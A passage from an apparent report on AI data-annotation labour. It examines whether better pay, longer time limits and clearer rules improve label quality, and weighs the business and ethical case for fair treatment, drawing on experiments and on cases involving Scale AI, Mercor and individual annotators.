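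The models' hate speech predictions also differed less than the labels did. Agreement between majority labels from different layouts was 0.48 to 0.60, while agreement between the models' predictions was 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each majority label came from only three people, so much of the disagreement between labels was probably random and partly averaged out in training. The difference between two groups' labels can therefore be larger than the difference between the models trained on them.

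### Ten minutes or eight weeks

Most of the experiments on pay and time limits were short. The tasks Ho, Suri and colleagues used to test bonuses took minutes, while a full eight weeks in the Chennai job came to 280 hours.

The Chennai results suggest that a short experiment can miss much of the effect of working conditions. On easy tasks, home workers were about 9 per cent slower than office workers on the first day and about 10 per cent slower after that. On hard tasks, such as copying handwriting, the gap grew from 19 per cent on the first day to 33 per cent afterwards, because the office workers learned faster. A one-day trial on easy tasks would have shown only the 9 per cent gap.

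Most of the extra gap opened within the first week, so an experiment may need only several days to capture differences in learning. Other effects would take longer to appear. An annotator's threshold for calling a post harmful might shift over months, and turnover can affect only tasks that last long enough for annotators to leave.

Someone who takes part in a short study on Prolific can't lose her job over it, so she may feel less pressure than an employee with the same time limit. But she is also new to the task, and a tight limit may hurt her work more than that of someone who has done the task for a year. We therefore can't correct the results of short experiments simply by scaling up the effects they find.

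### What companies keep private

Vendors probably hold much of the data that outside researchers need, including how long each annotator spent on each item, their accuracy on gold questions and when their pay changed. Vendors rarely have a reason to share it. One that disclosed that its time limits were lowering data quality would give clients a reason to leave, so the lack of published evidence of harm doesn't show that there is little harm.

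Confidentiality agreements also limit what annotators can tell researchers. Dias reports that workers often have to sign one when they accept a task, and that many projects have a nickname but no named client. One project on Telus's platform, called "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Workers who don't know the client can describe their conditions accurately but can't link their work to a model.

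Companies could disclose more, and two indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concern annotators. One covers the pay, location and protections of the workers behind a company's main sources of human-generated data, and the other covers the instructions they receive. The companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the whole index, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). That average includes unrelated subjects such as water use, so it doesn't show how much companies disclose about data workers.

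None of the index's 34 indicators on how companies build their models covers the accuracy of the labels. Even if a company got full marks, outsiders would know what its annotators earned but not how many mistakes they made.

Atkin and colleagues avoided the problem by setting up their own data-entry operation and commissioning software that logged every worker's speed, errors and idle time. This gave them control that a vendor would probably not grant, but the operation had room for only 25 office workers at a time, and hiring took 15 months.

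### What workers' accounts can establish

Few company records are available, so much of what the public knows about annotation comes from annotators themselves. The Data Workers' Inquiry pays them to investigate their own workplaces and publish the results in whatever form they choose. One film covers the inadequate training of annotators in Syria, and another covers how strictly time and quality are managed in platform work in Brazil.

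*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes a project that engaged 25 workers between 2023 and 2025, for 50 to 70 hours each at €35 an hour. The workers received training in research methods and then interviewed or surveyed their colleagues. Lawyers reviewed each piece before publication. Three people who moderated Meta's platforms for Telus Digital in Germany made a podcast under pseudonyms. They distorted their voices and spoke German so that nobody would recognise their accents in English.

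This approach can reach people who wouldn't talk to their employer or a visiting academic, and it is good for finding out how conditions affect the work. For example, a vendor's log might record that a rater spent four minutes on an answer, but only the rater can explain that she spent them asking a chatbot.

A single account can also show that a task was impossible to do properly. If the Telus rater's account is accurate, a rater given five minutes to check a three-hour video could watch less than 3 per cent of it at normal speed, whether or not that rater's experience was typical.

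It is much harder to learn from testimony how often such things happen. The Inquiry accepted only workers who were already involved in organising, for example through a union or works council. Miceli and colleagues had good reason for this, since these workers can better handle the risk of retaliation, but they may also work in places with more to complain about. The bias could also run the other way if annotators in the worst jobs are too frightened to organise.

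Miceli and colleagues say openly that the project is politically committed to challenging exploitation. This commitment may affect which workplaces and problems the project covers, though it doesn't make an account false. The workers didn't all share the organisers' views. Miceli and colleagues describe one participant who supported neoliberal economic policies.

Several reports may also come from the same few people. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan annotator whose pay per task appeared in Dawn's report, made an animated film for the Inquiry and testified at the European Parliament. Treating the news story, the film and the testimony as independent sources would count her three times. She and her colleagues decided not to name the platforms they worked on, which protects them but makes the details harder to check.

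None of this work was designed to measure label quality. For that purpose, it may be most useful as a guide that experimenters could use to choose which working conditions to test and at what levels.

### Experiments that would answer the question

A vendor could randomly assign tasks on a live project either the usual time limit or twice as long, so no annotator would have less time than before. If the vendor pays by the task, it would also have to raise the pay for tasks with the longer limit. Otherwise, hourly earnings on those tasks would fall, and the experiment would change both time limits and pay.

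An experiment to measure this effect would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 83 and 85 per cent accuracy, it would need about 5,300 labels in each group if every label were independent. Labels from the same person aren't independent, because some people are more accurate than others. If each annotator supplies 100 labels and the correlation between those labels is 0.05, each group would need about 31,000 labels from 310 annotators.

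Giving each annotator both limits at different times would need far fewer people, since the vendor could compare her work under one limit with her work under the other. But an annotator who has just rushed through 50 tasks may still be tired when she starts on those with the longer limit. Switching limits from week to week would reduce this problem.

Experts could then re-rate a sample of the items without knowing which time limit the annotator had. They would need enough time to check facts, and should see some items twice so that the vendor can measure the experts' consistency. They should also record whether the annotators' mistakes favour longer or more confident replies. On matters of taste, ratings from a large panel with no time limit would be a better standard than a few experts' opinions.

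Pay is harder to vary within one team, but a vendor could give 12 teams the same raise in random order, one team a month, and send every team items drawn at random from the same pool. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent in the first team and from 81 to 83 per cent in the teams still waiting, the estimated effect of the raise is 2 points. The waiting teams might hear about the raise and take less care because they feel underpaid, which would inflate the estimate. Teams in different offices would be less likely to find out.

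To separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on recruitment, a vendor could advertise some jobs at $15 an hour and others at $20, then unexpectedly pay $20 to half of the people hired at $15. Comparing the two halves would show whether the same kind of recruit works better for more money. Comparing the half given the raise with the people hired at $20 would show whether the higher advertised rate attracted better annotators, since both groups would earn the same.

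Random assignment also fails if people leave because of the group they are in. In the first waves of the Chennai experiment, 50 people who wanted to work at home were assigned to the office, and 40 of them quit immediately. Atkin and colleagues then offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a week's earnings, for completing the first week. In later waves, people who didn't get their choice were no more likely to leave than those who did. The estimated effect on speed was 18 per cent with or without the early waves, but the researchers couldn't have known that in advance.

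Researchers have therefore tried parts of the ideal experiment. The Chennai study and the four-week study of students typing questionnaires each randomly varied a working condition for weeks. *Annotation Sensitivity* changed the task and measured the effect on the trained models. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied pay or time limits for weeks in a real annotation job and then measured the effect on trained models.

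An experiment could compare models trained on labels from two groups of annotators with different working conditions. It would need several training runs for each group, because two models can differ by chance even when they learn from the same labels. It would also need a test set that neither group had rated. Otherwise, a reward model trained on hurried ratings could score well just by predicting other hurried ratings.

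## Does ethical sourcing pay for itself in better data?

Ethical sourcing means buying data work on terms that include fair pay, security, safety and a say for workers. Its supporters often argue that these terms also benefit the buyer. Partnership on AI, an industry-funded non-profit, argues for example that undervaluing data workers harms data quality as well as the workers' wellbeing.

This business case depends on four claims:

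- Better conditions raise the quality of labels.
- Buyers can tell better labels from worse ones.
- The improvement is worth more to the buyer than it costs.
- No cheaper method achieves the same improvement.

All four have to hold for the same condition and the same task. A bonus that helps proofreaders find typos may do nothing for people transcribing an unfamiliar accent. Some results even show worse work under better conditions. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, for example, found fewer typos when their pay was guaranteed.

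The cheaper methods are mainly averaging several labels and testing annotators to keep the best. Better conditions can beat averaging. In the wheelchair-access experiment, three people using the vague standard would spend more than twice as much total time per photograph as one person with clear rules, and their majority vote would be no more accurate. Testing is harder to beat on simple tasks. Hata and colleagues could predict a worker's later accuracy from her first five tasks, so a buyer of image descriptions could drop weak annotators early without changing conditions for the rest.

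### The break-even rule

Let Δc be the extra cost per label, Δe the fall in the error rate, and L what one error costs the buyer. Better conditions pay for themselves if

Δc < Δe × L

Dividing the extra cost per label (Δc) by the reduction in the error rate (Δe) gives the break-even cost of an error. Suppose a buyer pays 10 cents per label, and a 20 per cent raise reduces the error rate from 15 to 13 per cent. For every 100 labels, the raise costs $2 and avoids two errors, so it saves money only if an error costs the buyer more than $1, or ten times the original price of a label. Raises are an expensive way to avoid errors because the buyer pays extra for every label, including the 85 that would have been right anyway.

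The cost of an error, L, varies enormously. One wrong label among a million photographs may cost almost nothing, but a wrong answer to a maths problem could cost more than the $100 or so spent on annotation, because the training program would reward the model for repeating the mistake. Developers rarely publish estimates of L, so outsiders can usually work out only how large it would have to be for ethical sourcing to pay for itself.

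### Clear rules compared with a bonus

Laux and colleagues tested clear rules and a £3 bonus. The rules prevented 10.7 errors per 100 photographs and increased annotation time by 15 per cent, while the bonus prevented 1.9 errors and increased annotation time by 27 per cent.

The table applies the break-even rule to these results. It uses a wage of £4.50 an hour, one of the two ways the paper describes the base pay. The paper doesn't report how many people earned the bonus, so the table assumes 68 per cent did, which is the chance of earning it for someone with the average accuracy of those offered it.

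| Change | Extra cost per 1,000 labels | Errors avoided per 1,000 labels | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules instead of a vague standard | £0.49 | 107 | About 0.5p |
| £3 bonus for every 100 photographs, as in the experiment | £21.27 | 19 | £1.12 |
| £3 bonus for every hour of work | £2.62 | 19 | 14p |

The last row sets the bonus at two-thirds of base pay, as Laux and colleagues describe it. That row is partly a guess, because nobody tested whether a bonus spread over an hour would work as well as one for less than five minutes of labelling. Even if we generously assume it would, avoiding an error with the rules costs about a thirtieth as much as with the bonus. Laux and colleagues suggest that a smaller bonus might be more efficient, which further trials could test.

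The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because the researchers scored everyone against those same rules. Laux and colleagues also didn't measure the cost of writing the rules. A client pays that cost only once, so it matters less as the project grows. If writing the rules cost £1,000 and each error cost the client 10p, the rules would save £10.21 per 1,000 labels and break even after about 98,000 labels.

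Laux and colleagues point out that a client could avoid paying for the slower work by paying per image instead of per hour. But at the same rate per image, an annotator who takes 2.95 seconds instead of 2.56 earns 13 per cent less per hour. Clearer guidelines could therefore give the client better data while lowering the annotators' hourly pay, unless the client raised the rate per image by 15 per cent.

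### From the experiment to policy

In *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a peer-reviewed commentary, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in clearer instructions and better pay, because better annotation can lead to better AI systems. They also call for more testing of instruction design as a step towards common annotation standards, which scientists would need to review datasets properly and people would need to oversee AI systems effectively.

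Their earlier working paper, which is more specific about pay, says that policymakers should require adequate compensation and that paying more than the local living wage shouldn't be excessively costly for large technology companies. For annotators who earn less than $2 an hour, a raise of two-thirds would be a little over a dollar an hour. The paper also recommends documenting annotators' instructions and pay so that auditors can examine both.

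The evidence supports the advice on instructions much better than the advice on pay. The experiment offered a bonus for accuracy rather than a higher wage for everyone, so it doesn't show that a living wage would improve labels. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that companies have used performance-based pay to cut labour costs and that it may harm people who score poorly.

One good reason to require better pay, even if it already benefits developers, is that developers don't bear the full cost of their errors. If a navigation app learned from labels that wrongly marked some entrances as barrier-free, a wheelchair user might cross a city to find a step at the door, at little or no cost to the developer. If each error costs the developer 1p and the app's users £5, a bonus that prevents errors at £1.12 each would lose the developer money but benefit society overall. This is a strong argument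 for requiring accurate data, but not necessarily for requiring better pay, because a regulator could set an accuracy standard and let developers choose the cheapest way to meet it.

### Conditions with no measured return

Answering annotators' questions probably pays for itself on many projects, because one quick reply can prevent hundreds of identical errors. Giving annotators more time also pays for itself on items where they use it to check something. The financial case is much weaker for conditions that mainly protect annotators when they aren't working.

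In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association is drawing up a code of conduct for employers that includes sick leave and maternity leave, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The association says one vendor, CloudFactory, is already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. No experiment appears to have measured how sick leave or maternity leave affects label quality, and the research on counselling for moderators didn't measure accuracy either.

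Under the break-even rule, sick pay might not pay for itself even if it improved the data. Suppose an annotator works 250 days a year and is ill on five of them. Without sick pay, she works through her illness and is 10 percentage points less accurate on those days. Paying her to stay at home adds about 2 per cent to the cost of her labels and lowers her annual error rate by 0.2 percentage points. The developer saves money only if an error costs more than ten times the price of a label. This calculation leaves out the main purpose of sick pay, which is to let her recover without losing a week's wages.

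Conditions such as sick pay and counselling may still have benefits that nobody has measured. Sick pay, for example, might persuade experienced annotators to stay. But without measurements, supporters can only guess that these conditions will give developers better data.

Bad working conditions can also cost a vendor money through lawsuits. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time, invasive monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material, according to bianet. The risk of a lawsuit gives vendors a reason to treat annotators better even if doing so wouldn't improve the labels. This incentive is weaker where annotators have little legal protection or can't afford to sue.

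### When buyers can't see quality

A vendor that spends more on its annotators has to charge more or accept a lower profit. Suppose a careful label costs a vendor 12 cents to produce and is worth 16 cents to the buyer, while a careless one costs 6 cents and is worth 7. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and expects equal numbers of each, will pay at most 11.5 cents. The careful vendor would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market or switches to careless labels. Buyers then expect only careless labels and pay no more than 7 cents, although a price of 14 cents for careful labels would have benefited both buyer and vendor.

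Economists call this adverse selection, and it could explain some of the price competition between vendors. SOMO found that large technology companies influence annotators' conditions through price pressure, tight deadlines and moving contracts between vendors. This finding doesn't prove that hidden quality is the cause, since some buyers may prefer cheap data and accept the errors.

Vendors hold information that buyers normally don't see. Scale AI kept spreadsheets that marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Outsiders learned of these ratings only because the company had left the files in public Google Docs. A buyer who receives a finished dataset usually can't tell how the vendor rated the person who produced each label.

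Some buyers do notice poor work. Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, used Scale AI to identify items in scenes. One of its founding engineers told The Information that the company wasn't impressed with the labels, which seemed almost AI-generated (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). Dexterity switched to a smaller vendor, Segments.ai, whose software also lets Dexterity's own employees label images, but only after a couple of years with Scale AI.

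Dexterity's engineers could tell whether a parcel was labelled correctly by looking at the picture, but a developer buying preference data can't tell from a rating whether the rater checked the facts or chose the longer answer. So competition on quality probably works better for object labels than for comparisons of chatbot replies. A buyer could reduce the problem by sending the same few hundred items to two vendors and having experts judge the results without knowing which vendor supplied them. But experts also disagree about replies of similar quality, so comparing vendors on those would take many more items.

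### Spam at Scale AI and the move to its rivals

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report, based on internal documents, about Scale AI's work for Google. The documents covered a programme called Bulba Experts between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors were supposed to be authorities in their fields, but many submitted gibberish, false information or text from a chatbot. A former manager said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also recalled the company assigning 800 spammers to one team.

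Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and Scale's reply is about what it delivered. Neither shows how much spam reached Google or affected its models.

Landymore links the spam to low pay and bad conditions, but the details point at least as much to poor vetting. One former contributor said that people "made so much money" from the work. Higher pay without better checks might have attracted even more spammers. Scale AI's reported response also made conditions worse for honest annotators, since some of its guidelines called for rejecting or removing annotators from entire countries, including Kenya and Venezuela.

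In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, and several large clients began to leave Scale AI. OpenAI said it had already been winding down its work with Scale AI because it needed more expertise than the vendor could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). An unnamed source told Metz that OpenAI had come to rely more on other vendors, including Mercor, a newer company that recruits professionals to train AI models.

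Competitors gave another explanation in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), saying that developers didn't want Meta to find out what data they were using. Garrett Lord, who runs the rival vendor Handshake, said that demand for his company's services had tripled overnight. Lord, whose company sells human data, also estimated that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on it.

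The move to more expensive vendors shows that developers will pay for scarce knowledge, and perhaps for secrecy, but it is poor evidence that they will pay for better treatment of annotators. A developer that replaces a generalist paid $15 an hour with a chemist paid $80 has bought different skills, so the results can't show whether the generalist would have done better work for higher pay.

Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, said that its competitor Scale AI had lost its focus on quality. He put Mercor's average pay at $95 an hour, compared with roughly $30 at Scale AI. Scale AI replied that its measures of data quality were at "record highs", according to Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*. Both companies were trying to win customers, and an outsider can't check either claim about quality without seeing the labels.

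Pay also varies widely around the average. Mercor workers told Business Insider about a project that paid $16 an hour, although some contractors had earned as much as $60 on earlier projects. One worker said that another project had shut down and that a similar one had replaced it at $10 an hour less.

### High pay without good conditions

Well-paid annotators can still have little security. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about people training AI to do their old jobs, describes Katya, a former content marketer. She joined a Mercor project where people wrote questions for a chatbot, composed ideal answers and listed what made each answer good. She enjoyed the work, thought it paid well and was saving for the rent on a flat. Two days after she started, the project was suddenly put on hold, and several days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

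Mercor offered Katya another project on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She had just lost one project, so she accepted and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. Her later ratings may have been worse than if she had been rested, but nobody measured them. A higher hourly rate might not have helped, because she was working late out of fear that this project would disappear too.

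Vermes describes a similar case in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*. A woman with a doctorate who relied on food stamps took Mercor work at $55 an hour. Her contract ended two weeks after her first project.

In an account published by bianet, Victoria, the communications expert with the isolating onboarding, describes conditions getting worse during a project. The time allowed for each task was cut, and she wasn't paid when she ran over, while the workforce tripled. Her billable work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She spent much of the rest of her time refreshing the screen, unpaid, in case a task appeared. If she had earned $50 an hour for those three hours and spent another 20 waiting, her pay would have averaged about $6.50 an hour over the full 23 hours.

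Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some wrote "No DMs!" on their profiles to discourage private messages. Victoria left after a little over two months, and the project lost her experience. She describes several conditions likely to produce errors regardless of the advertised pay, but her account is one person's testimony and includes no measure of the data's quality.

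High pay may encourage clients to set tighter time limits. Cutting an hour-long task to 40 minutes saves about $32 if the annotator earns $95 an hour, but only $5 if she earns $15. The break-even rule that can justify a raise can also justify this cut, if the client expects the extra errors to cost less than the time saved. But errors in expert work are often expensive too, so the cut could cost more than it saves, and a client that can't detect the errors won't know if it does.

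Better conditions don't always come with better pay. Bianet reports that the Russian company Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor but has a reputation for stability and good team leaders. Even there, a team of 30 learned by email the end of their project, which one member had worked on for two years.

Such complaints don't seem to have hurt Mercor's sales. Its gross revenue reached about $2 billion a year by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Its clients may be getting excellent data, or they may be unable to tell whether they are.

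### If the data don't need it

The main ethical objection to defending fair treatment by its effect on data is that the argument no longer applies once better conditions stop improving the data. Suppose a careful experiment found that people copy handwriting just as accurately for $3 an hour as for $15. The business case would give a developer no reason to pay more than $3, even if the annotator couldn't live on it.

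Business reasons can even favour treating workers worse. If the risk of losing their pay made proofreaders more careful, a developer interested only in typos would keep their pay insecure. If the majority answer of three poorly paid annotators were better than the answer of one well-paid annotator for the same money, the developer would hire the three. An annotator who traces wounds on crime-scene photographs might label them perfectly and still have nightmares, and then counselling her would not improve the labels.

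A developer can owe annotators a living wage regardless of its effect on accuracy, and still welcome any improvement in accuracy that it may bring. Similarly, a guard on a factory machine protects workers' hands and also prevents stoppages, and nobody would remove it after learning that stoppages cost little. Laux and colleagues present better data as a further argument for fair wages, alongside the ethical one.

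The effect on data still matters to someone who accepts the ethical case for fair treatment, because it changes the net cost. If a living wage adds 2 cents to the cost of a label and avoids errors worth half a cent, it doesn't pay for itself. But the developer's net cost is 1.5 cents per label rather than 2, which may make the wage easier for a manager to defend.

Arguing for better working conditions on the grounds of data quality is risky, because a company may then demand proof that each condition improves the data. Supporters have no such proof for sick leave and counselling, and a company that agreed to them only to get better data could drop them after one disappointing pilot. A contract could avoid this by fixing minimum pay, sick leave and notice periods before the pilot starts, so that only spending above those minimums depends on the results.
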